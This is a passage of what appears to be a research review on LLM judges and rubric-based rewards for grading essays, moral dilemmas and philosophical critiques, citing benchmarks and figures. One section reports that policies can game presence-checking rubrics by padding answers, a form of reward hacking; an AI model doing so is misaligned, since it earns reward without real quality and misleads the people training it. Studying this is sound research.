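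The standard prompt defined novelty and warned judges against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods. Deleting only the warnings lowered the accuracy of all six judges by 5 to 13 percentage points. Deleting the definition as well raised their accuracy by 3 to 11 points from that lower level.

The criterion "makes an original argument" has the same weakness for an essay on the promise question. Suppose an essay argues that the promise no longer binds because the speaker made it by telephone. Few philosophers have defended that view, so the judge might reward it. A more useful criterion would be "the essay's new point gives a reason that applies to other cases and doesn't depend on an incidental detail of this one". The argument about release passes because it also covers promises to someone who has permanently lost consciousness. The telephone argument fails unless the essay explains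 why the telephone matters.

An essay can make a sweeping claim that is also shallow, so breadth can't be the only test. RQ-Bench's criterion would also penalise a close reading of one passage in Kant for staying close to its source, which a close reading should do. The designer should score breadth separately from the other qualities and compare the judge's scores with human ratings of both trivial and valuable new arguments.

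### Stories, other sciences and human reviewers

There is some similar evidence from longer texts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) collected ratings of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written short stories. People rated the two groups about equally novel (3.03 for human-written, 3.18 for machine-written), while the LLM judge gave them 4.20 and 4.90. On the human-written stories, the judge's ratings of surprise were almost uncorrelated with people's (0.01). The study used only one judge, so other models might do better.

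Judges can also give too little credit for novelty. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) tested six models on human-written research ideas that people had rated from 1 to 5. The models mostly gave 3s and 4s, and five of the six never correctly identified an idea rated 1 or 5. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside computer science. They asked 6,749 scientists to rate machine-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. Three judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale and never correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35. Judges that score this way overrate trivial ideas and underrate the most original ones.

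Other studies are more favourable to judges. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026), a judge's novelty scores differed from individual experts' scores by 1.70 points on average, about as much as the experts' scores differed from each other (1.73). *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a judge comparing research reports matched the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 88% accuracy on the pairs with generated ideas when its prompt included the warnings, with ties counted as half correct.

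Human reviewers can be misled too. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers who didn't know the source rated machine-written ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours on average carrying out one idea. Reviewers' novelty scores for the machine-written ideas fell from 5.78 to 4.73 out of 10 after the projects were finished, while scores for the human ideas stayed at about 4.9.

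The 2024 reviewers had the opposite preference to RQ-Bench's two experts, and the 2024 study had far more participants. One likely reason for the difference is that RQ-Bench used questions from highly cited papers, while researchers in the earlier study wrote their ideas for the experiment. Human ratings of novelty are therefore also an imperfect standard, especially when raters see only a proposal.

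### When removing the reference rewards difference

A judge may penalise an essay for differing from the reference answer, but reward it for being different when there is no reference. The anchoring effect measures only how verdicts change when the reference is added, so it can't detect the second error. If judges' pairwise verdicts also serve as training rewards, the policy may learn to add unusual details instead of developing better arguments.

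It may also learn to repeat one kind of novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' ideas concentrate on connecting and combining existing work, while human-written papers vary more.

An essay judge could be tested by adding an unusual but irrelevant claim to a copy of each of several sound, conventional essays. Human readers would confirm that the additions didn't improve the essays. If the judge still scored the altered copies higher for originality, it would be rewarding apparent novelty.

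RQ-Bench's results may not carry over to essays, because its questions average only 25 words and give a judge little to assess beyond the framing. In an essay, the writer has to defend the new idea, so the judge has more chances to notice if it is trivial. But the extra length also gives a fluent writer more room to make a trivial idea look important.

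## Rubrics as rewards: where the criteria come from and what they leave out

A rubric can specify which kinds of novelty the judge should discount without showing it a sample answer, which in principle removes the source of reference anchoring. But training takes thousands of rubrics, so a language model usually writes them, often from a reference answer. The evidence on such rubrics mostly concerns how good the trained models become or how closely judges match experts, and almost none of it measures the penalty on novel answers.

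### From criteria to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In one, the judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and a program computes the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Each criterion's label determines its weight, which is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.8 for a pitfall that the answer should avoid.

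Suppose a model has written this rubric for the promise question after reading the reference essay, which argues that the dead person keeps a claim:

| Criterion | Weight | Agreeing essay | Dissenting essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the promise still binds | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains that death does not cancel the claim | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Answers an objection to its thesis | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
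| Reports other writers' views accurately | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Is easy to follow | 0.3 | No | Yes |

The agreeing essay scores 3.4/3.7, or 0.92, and the dissenting one 1.7/3.7, or 0.46. Without the two content criteria at the top, the dissenting essay would score higher, 1.00 to 0.82. It also gets no credit for its argument about release, because no criterion mentions it.

Alternatively, the judge can see the whole rubric and give one overall grade from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge then decides how much each criterion matters. It could credit a good argument that the rubric omits, although Gunjal and colleagues prompt it to grade by how well the answer satisfies the rubric.

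### Rubrics written with and without a reference

Gunjal and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, where a judge model checks replies to health questions against criteria that clinicians wrote. The table gives the trained models' scores in percent. The rubric rows use the overall grade.

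| What the judge saw besides the answer | Trained on 20,000 medical questions | Trained on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.9 | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.6 | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference | – | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference | 31.9 | 35.9 |

On the medical questions, rubrics did about as well as the references they were written from. On HealthBench prompts, the best design was a rubric written from a reference, which did four points better than a judge that sees the reference. Rubrics written without a reference matched that judge.

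A better rubric writer can recover part of that loss. When six models wrote rubrics without references, the scores ranged from 31.1% with Qwen-32B to 34.2% with GPT-4o. Newer models might narrow the gap further.

HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because its own scores come from lists of specific points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with no such lists, the model trained with the reference judge scored 37.8%, and the models trained with the two versions of the overall-grade rubric scored 36.6% and 38.6%. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

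Gunjal and colleagues also tested judges directly on 3,027 pairs, each containing a clinician-vetted answer and a copy that a model had deliberately made worse. Judges picked the better answer most often when given a rubric written from a reference, less often when the rubric was written without one, and least often with no rubric. If the references were the vetted answers, as seems likely, that partly explains the ranking, because judges using the reference-based rubrics were checking each good answer against criteria drawn from that same answer.

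A fixed rubric of general criteria, which required every answer to be correct, complete, concise and useful, did poorly. Models trained with it on HealthBench prompts scored 29.0%, compared with 37.2% for models trained with rubrics specific to each prompt. A judge that can't tell whether medical advice is correct gets little help from a criterion requiring correctness. For an essay on a disputed question, "answers the strongest objection" is more helpful because the judge can look for the objection and the reply in the text.

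### How one answer's details become requirements

One of the paper's examples shows how a rubric can reintroduce anchoring. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a formula to calculate 780 milliequivalents (mEq), then recommends giving only about 150 at first, for safety. It describes that lower dose as prudent but doesn't calculate it.

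The rubric turns the dose into an essential criterion: the answer "must state a clear recommendation of administering about 150 mEq". An answer that argued well for a different partial dose would fail that criterion and, with the weights above, score 0.81 if it met all the others. If it also used a different formula, it would fail the criteria on the formula and on the 780 calculation, and score 0.48.

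The model that writes the rubric, rather than the judge, receives instructions that describe the reference as "an ideal response but not necessarily exhaustive" and say to use it only as guidance. In this case, the instructions didn't stop one answer's dose from becoming a requirement. A single example can't show how often that happens, and a precise requirement can be right for a drug dose.

A judge that sees only the rubric is also less able to correct the problem than one that sees the reference. The rubric's "must state" gives no sign that the requirement came from one sample answer, whereas a reference essay is at least recognizable as a sample.

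The more a reference contains, the more of it can end up in the rubric. In another example, the reference is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Its rubric has seven criteria, mostly taken from the question. One of them asks about "immulcifiers", apparently the question's misspelling of emulsifiers. The reference would score only 0.35 on its own rubric, because it gives the right conclusion and avoids the listed pitfall but explains nothing. A thousand-word reference essay has far more material that could become criteria.

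For essays, a designer could look for such requirements by having the model write a second rubric from an equally good essay that argues the opposite side. If either essay fails a criterion drawn from the other, that criterion probably describes the other essay's position or argument, and a person could then decide whether to delete it.

### One overall grade or many separate answers

In Gunjal and colleagues' medical training runs, the overall grade worked better than the weighted sum (31.9% versus 29.8% with rubrics from GPT-4o, and 31.1% versus 25.6% with rubrics from o3-mini). They suggest that a judge can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights can.

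In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues argue for separate weighted criteria because these allow partial credit. An answer that meets some of the criteria earns some of the reward, which gives the policy more information than a pass/fail result or a single holistic score. Motwani and colleagues made a similar case for comparing stories on one criterion at a time.

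The research organisation RAND compared the two approaches on answers that experts had graded. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five methods:

- giving the judge one whole rubric in one prompt
- having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail
- checking a list of items one at a time
- splitting the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria
- letting a program called DSPy search for a better prompt

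The four benchmarks were 235 argumentative essays by American school students, answers to specialist biology questions, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests (HarmBench).

The report's main finding is that the whole rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that figure comes from comparing stronger judge models with weaker ones given the same whole rubric, not from comparing whole rubrics with split ones. It covers only HarmBench and the DNA task. On HarmBench, the weaker judge was Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading.

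The detailed results compare whole and split rubrics. The table gives the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts', as a percentage of the scale.

| Judge | Essays, whole rubric | Essays, split rubric | HarmBench, whole rubric | HarmBench, split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
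| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 |

The split rubric did worse every time, but the loss on the essays was small, and only 0.2 points for GPT-4.1. On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of 13.4% is about two thirds of a grade.

Splitting the essay rubric may not be the whole cause. A model divided the rubric into two criteria with three subcriteria each, and a program then chose the weights that worked best on 85 machine-written examples. Dev and colleagues suspect the program fitted the weights too closely to those examples. With better weights, the split rubric might have matched the whole one.

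Checking items one at a time helped weaker judges on the biology questions, which each had their own list of up to 22 items. It reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%, but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0% to 14.4%. With only 48 answers, only Haiku's change clearly exceeds chance. On the DNA task, the same method increased every judge's error.

Separate questions therefore seem most useful when each item is a definite fact and the judge has trouble keeping track of a long list, as ComplexEval's judges did in role-play. An essay's quality depends more on how its parts work together. A single grade can reflect that, and it gives the judge some freedom to credit an argument that the rubric's author didn't foresee, but it also lets the judge's own opinions affect the result. RAND measured agreement with experts on ordinary school essays, so its results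 don't show which method grades unusual arguments more fairly.

### Writer-R1: criteria mined from the prompt

A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone can't copy a reference's conclusions into it. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) builds such rubrics for writing tasks in three steps. The model Qwen3-32B first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that the piece should have, at least half of them specific to the request. It then merges overlapping qualities until five to eight remain. Finally, it describes what each score range looks like for each quality.

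The levels for argument quality might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion and whether the writer explains the connection. An essay on either side of the promise question could reach the top level.

The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the highest possible sum. Each quality has five to eight levels and each level covers two points, so a quality with eight levels counts 1.6 times as much as one with five, whether or not it matters more.

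Writer-R1 also gives the writing model a rubric, which a small model produces for each new request. The next table compares WritingBench scores for the three-step rubrics with scores for rubrics that the same model wrote in a single call. WritingBench grades many kinds of writing by criteria specific to each request.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | All tasks | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
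| Fine-tuning on examples, no rubric | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning with single-call rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning with three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

The three-step rubrics produced a much better writer, but the advantage appeared before reinforcement learning, the stage that used rubrics as rewards. During fine-tuning, the rubric was used to select the best of five example answers and to show the writer what to aim for. Reinforcement learning then added 0.047 with either kind of rubric, though on literature and art it added more with the single-call rubrics (0.13) than with the three-step ones (0.07). The results are better evidence that careful rubrics make good instructions than that they make better rewards.

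Four experts also rated the trained model's work higher, giving it an average score of 0.708, compared with 0.546 for the original 4-billion-parameter model. They used the same criteria and scale as the judge models, so neither evaluation would have measured a quality that the criteria omitted.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how varied the writing is. Giving the writer the rubric could reduce variety, because every attempt at a prompt starts from the same five to eight aims. Requiring criteria specific to the request could also bring content back into the rubric. For the promise question, a model might list "considers whether the dead have interests", which sounds neutral but would penalize an essay that argues entirely from release.

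### CriticGen: criteria written for one answer

If the rubric writer reads the answer first, it can add criteria for an argument that nobody expected. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a separate rubric for each answer to maths and reasoning questions. The criteria cover clarity, correctness and internal consistency, such as whether the conclusion follows from the earlier steps. Another model scores the answer from 0 to 5 on each criterion, gives a reason, suggests a change and rewrites the answer.

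Human raters compared these rubrics with a fixed list of nine criteria on 240 answers. On a five-point scale, they rated the new rubrics 3.97 for relevance, compared with 3.33 for the fixed list, and 4.24 for coverage of the answer's likely faults, compared with 4.03. The raters judged the rubrics themselves, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new ones led to fairer scores.

CriticGen's scores correlated at 0.956 with the benchmark's scores, which came from GPT-5. Du and colleagues kept only the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with GPT-5, so the correlation shows that a small model can imitate three large ones where they agree. The large models might disagree about an unusual answer, and the filter would then have removed it.

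Such rubrics could make room for unexpected essays, but they could also excuse weak ones. For the release essay, one criterion might be whether it shows that a promise depends on the possibility of release. That is a fair test of its argument, and no rubric drawn from the reference would contain it. The criteria for self-consistency also favour neither side.

But a criterion fitted to an essay can also be easier to meet. Suppose a dull essay surveys the debate without taking a side. Its rubric covers clear summaries and balance, and it scores 5 on both. The release essay's rubric covers a convincing account of release and an explanation of why duties to the living remain, and it scores 4 and 3. The survey averages 5 and the release essay 3.5 because the survey's criteria were easier to meet. A self-consistent essay can likewise score well despite a silly premise, such as that promises made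 by telephone bind nobody.

Using a different rubric for each answer matters little when the purpose is feedback on one draft, which is CriticGen's main use, but it matters a great deal in GRPO, because a group's average reward means little if its answers were scored with different rubrics. *Open Rubric System* partly avoids the problem by writing criteria after reading both answers and applying them to both. To test answer-specific rubrics on essays, researchers could grade strong, unusual essays and weak ones twice, once with a fixed rubric and once with individual rubrics. If the individual rubrics raised the scores of both groups equally, they would only be making the judge more lenient.

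### Rubrics that only look for faults

Most training rubrics reward what an answer contains far more than they penalise what it gets wrong. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) created for its experiments, 90.2% of the criteria check that something is present and 8.6% check that something is absent. A policy can satisfy such a rubric by adding material, and it loses little if the additions make the whole answer worse. The paper found that even strong judges with a rubric can favour answers that judges without one rate lower overall.

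Relying on penalties has a different drawback, which Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) observed in *Creative Priming* when they trained a model to write hints. The hint, or primer, suggests an angle on a prompt, such as building a scene around an object that shouldn't exist in the story's era. A second model, which training leaves unchanged, reads the hint and writes the story or reply. The hint-writer's reward multiplies several numbers, including the quality and variety of those answers and a judge's rubric grade for the hint alone.

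The researchers compared two rubrics for hints. One averages marks for five good qualities, including how specific the hint is and whether it offers a way of thinking about the prompt. The other starts at 100 and subtracts 10 points for each of three serious faults, such as piling up unrelated strategies, and 3 points for each of four minor ones, such as giving advice that would suit any prompt.

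They then collected 64 answers to each of 100 prompts and clustered them by meaning. They also counted clusters after discarding answers that fell below the usual quality for the prompt or were too similar to what the second model writes without a hint.

| Training | Rubric for the hint | All clusters | Clusters after filtering | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for unusual answers | Good qualities | 39.5 | 16.1 | 88.2 |
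| No reward for unusual answers | Faults only | 34.1 | 10.4 | 88.9 |
| Reward for unusual answers | Good qualities | 45.3 | 22.8 | 85.7 |
| Reward for unusual answers | Faults only | 48.4 | 21.5 | 83.6 |

Without a direct reward for unusual answers, the fault-only rubric reduced the filtered count by about a third, from 16.1 to 10.4. The count of all clusters fell less, from 39.5 to 34.1. Answer quality hardly changed, so most of the loss was in answers that were both good and unusual. Albalak and colleagues explain that the rubric discourages mistakes but never rewards a hint for being useful, so the model converged on safe hints that did little to vary the answers.

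The two rubrics also differ in range. One gives 58 out of 100 even to a hint with all seven faults, while the other can go down to zero. But a narrower range of grades should give the rewards for variety more influence, and variety still fell. This suggests that the criteria for good qualities helped preserve variety. The reported margins of error reflect differences between prompts, so another training run could give a somewhat different gap.

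When the researchers directly rewarded answers that were unusual for the model, the two rubrics gave similar results. The choice of rubric mattered when nothing else in the reward favoured such answers, as is usual for an essay judge. A rubric that only deducted marks for factual errors, contradictions and irrelevant material could give the dull survey of the promise debate full marks, while the judge would have more chances to find fault with any ambitious argument.

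## Moral dilemmas and philosophical critiques: rubrics that grade reasoning and not conclusions

A quality rubric for a disputed question works only if people can recognise good reasoning for a conclusion they reject. Researchers have tested this with moral dilemmas and critiques of philosophical arguments. Most of their evidence is about agreement with human raters, but one experiment compares good arguments for opposite conclusions, which comes closer to measuring how much graders mark down an argument because they disagree with its conclusion.

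### MoReBench: criteria for arguing about a dilemma

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts in moral philosophy write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria in total. They told the experts to stay as neutral as possible between moral theories and to write criteria that would fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. A second expert reviewed each rubric.

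Each criterion has a weight from −3 (a serious fault) to +3 (something essential). The score is the weighted share of criteria the answer satisfies, as in the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. An answer that avoids a fault weighted −3 earns 3 points.

In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition notices that Alex, the most reliable climber, is mildly confused, an early sign of altitude sickness. Turning back would forfeit data that might help to treat oxygen deprivation. Maya, the team's physiologist and Alex's friend, wants to continue and says she can monitor Alex. The rubric has 20 criteria, which fall into five groups:

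| Subject of the criteria | Number | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the dilemma and the values at stake | 6 | 15 |
| Reasons to push on | 5 | 12 |
| Reasons to turn back | 4 | 10 |
| A clear conclusion that follows from the reasoning | 3 | 8 |
| Faults to avoid | 2 | 6 |

An argument for either choice can earn all 51 points if it also discusses the other side's reasons. But suppose an essay argues that Alex is too confused to consent to the risk, and that this settles the matter. No criterion mentions consent, and the essay loses 11 points if it leaves out grants, reputations and Maya's wishes because its argument makes them irrelevant. It could lose 3 more for claiming that one option is always right. The rubric treats the two choices about equally, but it favours essays that weigh many considerations over those that rely on one.

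A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Two human experts given the same task agreed with a kappa of 0.75. The judge's F1 score against the human labels, which accounts for both missed and false matches, was 76 out of 100 in its worst category. People and the judge can therefore mostly tell whether an answer meets a criterion, but these figures don't measure whether the criteria describe good reasoning.

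### Do the criteria favour a conclusion?

Chiu and colleagues tested their rubrics for bias on 30 dilemmas. Six experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality, each defending a randomly assigned choice. Five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite choice. The two sets of high-quality arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). The rubrics did distinguish between the three levels of quality.

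The comparison can't detect a bias whose direction changes from one dilemma to the next. Suppose each rubric favours one of the two choices in its dilemma by 0.2. Because the researchers assigned the choices at random, the first group of writers would defend the favoured choice in about half the dilemmas, and the average gap would be close to zero. A better measure would be the size of the gap within each dilemma, regardless of its direction. The researchers could compare it with the gap between two equally good arguments for the same choice.

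Some criteria specify the conclusion that the reasoning should reach. The instructions allow this mainly when an AI system itself has to act (41% of the dilemmas) or when all reasonable arguments lead to the same conclusion. Reviewers had to consider whether such a rubric also covered the other side's reasons, but they could keep the required conclusion. It is unclear how many criteria specify one.

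Other criteria favour a conclusion less openly. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had GPT-5.4 check whether all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas followed the instruction that a criterion should fit most good answers. GPT-5.4 proposed a replacement for each one that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria.

One of these criteria, from a dilemma about whether to take medication that a therapist recommends, required the answer to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. Someone arguing against the medication would have little reason to make that point. The new version requires the answer to address both the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating.

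A criterion can also take a side on a different question from the one in the dilemma. Zhu and Lazar quote a criterion for a dilemma about an AI system that could leave hints for the developers of its successors. The criterion requires the answer to avoid implying that the system has feelings or desires, but whether it does is a disputed philosophical question.

With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original rubrics had made the models' moral reasoning look worse than it was. This is plausible because even the experts' high-quality arguments had scored far below the maximum. But vaguer criteria are also easier to meet. Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, both met 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria that describe something desirable. Regrading the experts' low-, medium- and high-quality arguments with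 the new criteria would show whether the rubrics still separate them.

The 44% figure also depends on which model does the checking. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 marked 48% of the human-written criteria as failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 43% and Kimi K2.5 marked 30%. All three marked the same criterion as failed in only 24% of cases.

Model-written rubrics for the dilemmas had fewer criteria about particular outcomes than human-written ones. In a comparison covering 100 dilemmas, 36% of the criteria found only in the human rubrics concerned consequences, harms or benefits, compared with 15% of those found only in the models' rubrics. The models' criteria more often concerned whether the answer connected its reasoning to its conclusion or separated facts from assumptions. An essay on either side can meet such criteria, so they are closer to a quality rubric, while the human criteria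 are closer to a content rubric, even though their writers had instructions to avoid writing one.

### Govier's criteria: acceptable, relevant and sufficient

A rubric can apply the same questions to every argument instead of listing considerations. The philosopher Trudy Govier counts an argument as cogent if its premises are acceptable (reasonable to believe), are relevant to the conclusion, and together give sufficient grounds for it. An argument that generalises from one true and relevant example fails only the last condition.

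*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) used these criteria to grade how nine models defended their answers to 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable option. The models could give any answer. A judge identified the type of argument each answer used, such as an argument from analogy or from consequences. Argumentation theory pairs each common type with critical questions that could defeat an argument of that type, and the judge adapted these questions to the dilemma. After the model had replied to the questions, two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored its defence from 1 (criterion not met) to 3 (fully met).

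Under this method, the judge would ask different questions about the two essays on promises to the dead. It might ask whether a dead person can hold a claim when grading the essay that agrees with the reference, and whether any promises still bind when nobody can grant a release when grading the dissenting essay. Neither essay would lose marks for leaving out the other's argument. Some questions could be easier to answer than others, as with CriticGen's answer-specific rubrics, but scores were similar across the common types of argument.

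Every model did well on relevance. Most failures were on grounds, and on whether the defence as a whole dealt with the questions. Defences with low marks for grounds used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 13 times per 1,000 words, against 9 in the others. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric can't separate a justified qualification from an evasive one. A weak argument may need more hedging, but a writer who admits a difficulty could also lose marks.

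The rubric for the Himalayan climb, by contrast, deducts points for claiming that one option is always right. Neither rubric requires a particular conclusion, but a cautious essay would probably score higher under the climbing rubric than under Govier's criteria, and a confident essay would probably score lower.

The results break scores down by model, type of argument and criterion, but not by the choice the model defended, so they don't show whether the judges graded some conclusions more leniently. A natural next step would be to compare scores for defences of opposite choices in the same dilemma.

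### What 89.6% agreement between judges means

The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed any criterion in 89.6% of 3,389 cases. But only 18.2% of the scored defences had failed, so the judges would have agreed 70% of the time if each had failed that share at random. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.65, which is good but less impressive than the raw percentage.

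The judges agreed least about the models that failed often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 failed about half the time, and the judges disagreed on 29% and 30% of their defences. Kappa was about 0.4 for each, although formatting problems explain some of the disagreement about Llama. For each of the other seven models, the judges disagreed on less than 5% of defences, mainly because few of those defences failed.

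None of this measures how often the judges agree with people. A person reviewed the 352 defences on which the judges disagreed, but nobody checked the other 3,037. If both judges accepted the same bad argument, or rejected the same good one, the error stayed in the results. Both judges were also among the nine models being tested. GPT-5.4 received the highest average score, although the other judge, Claude, almost always agreed with it about whether GPT-5.4's defences had failed.

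### LMCA: rating critiques of philosophical arguments

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset of expert ratings from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Each item contains a short text defending a position and a critique of that text. Topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory and AI safety. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, September 2025) describes a version with 951 rated critiques of 442 positions and 1,458 ratings. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, listed 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

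Cooper and colleagues argue that it is easier to judge an objection than to settle the question it concerns. For example, philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is nearly irrelevant to someone who defends utilitarianism only for finite cases.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
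|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

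The overall rating starts from the product of centrality and strength, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. In an item on approval voting, where people may vote for as many candidates as they like, Emery Cooper gave one critique 0.5 for centrality and 0.67 for strength. The product is 0.34, and her overall rating was 0.35. Raters often disagree about how to divide a critique's merit between the two, so the researchers use only the product when they score models.

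Another item shows how a rater can judge the quality of reasoning separately from its conclusion. The position is an argument that is meant to derive a moral "ought" from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because reporting a moral belief isn't making a moral claim. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects that the premise "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" is partly a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so the difference in ratings comes entirely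 from the reasoning.

Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique a score of 0.9. It accepted the claim that the premise "smuggles in normative content" without considering whether reporting a belief means endorsing it.

### The ranking loss

To score a judge, Cooper and colleagues check whether it ranks critiques of the same position in the same order as an expert. If the expert's overall ratings are $r_i > r_j$ and the judge's are $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$, the loss for the pair is

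$$L_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r_i > \hat r_j \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if } \hat r_i = \hat r_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } \hat r_i < \hat r_j \end{cases}$$

If the expert rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a judge that reverses their order loses 0.02, and one that rates them equally loses 0.01. Cooper rated the two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia 1 and 0, so a judge that reverses those loses 1. Weighting errors by the size of the gap makes sense because a gap of 0.02 may be mostly noise.

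The losses are averages over the pairs for each position, and then over positions. Suppose an expert rates three critiques 1.00, 0.45 and 0.43. A judge that reverses only the two weaker critiques has a loss of 0.02/3, or about 0.007. A judge that puts the best critique last but orders the other two correctly has a loss of (0.55 + 0.57)/3, or about 0.37.

The loss doesn't measure how accurate the individual scores are. Opus 4 could have given the mistaken critique 0.9 and the good one 0.95 without being penalized. That is acceptable when a judge only ranks answers, but not when a developer uses its score to decide whether an essay is good enough. Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a second loss, which averages the errors in the individual ratings.

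### How models score on LMCA

The table gives the ranking loss for some of the models tested in 2025, measured against Cooper's ratings of 856 pairs. Lower is better.

| Judge | Ranking loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Random ratings should lose half the average gap between critiques, so that gap is about 0.35. GPT-5 loses about 23% of that gap. GPT-4o, which served as a judge in several of the experiments on references, did only slightly better than chance. The margin of error for most models is about 0.02.

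Newer models do better than those tested in 2025. In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reported a loss of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 when it reasoned before rating, and 0.065 when it rated immediately. The comparison is rough because the 2026 test was small and the dataset had grown. In 2025, turning on a model's reasoning mode had made little difference.

LMCA's headline score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Epoch AI reports an estimated ceiling of about 85, based on around 50 critiques that four to six people rated independently.

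A judge could rank many pairs of critiques correctly by recognising the researchers' style, without following the arguments. About half the critiques in the 2025 release came from language models, and these were disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong.

### Training a judge on the ratings

The project's researchers then used the ratings to train a judge. They started with Qwen 3.6-27B and asked it for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning. The rating is the average digit, weighted by the probability $p_d$ that the model gives to each:

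$$\hat r = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,p_d$$

This takes one pass through the model and gives the same result every time. It also requires only ratings from experts, which take much less work than written explanations.

Training moves the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If the rating corresponds to 6, the target gives 6 the highest probability, 5 and 7 somewhat less, and distant digits almost none. With target probabilities $q_d$, training minimises

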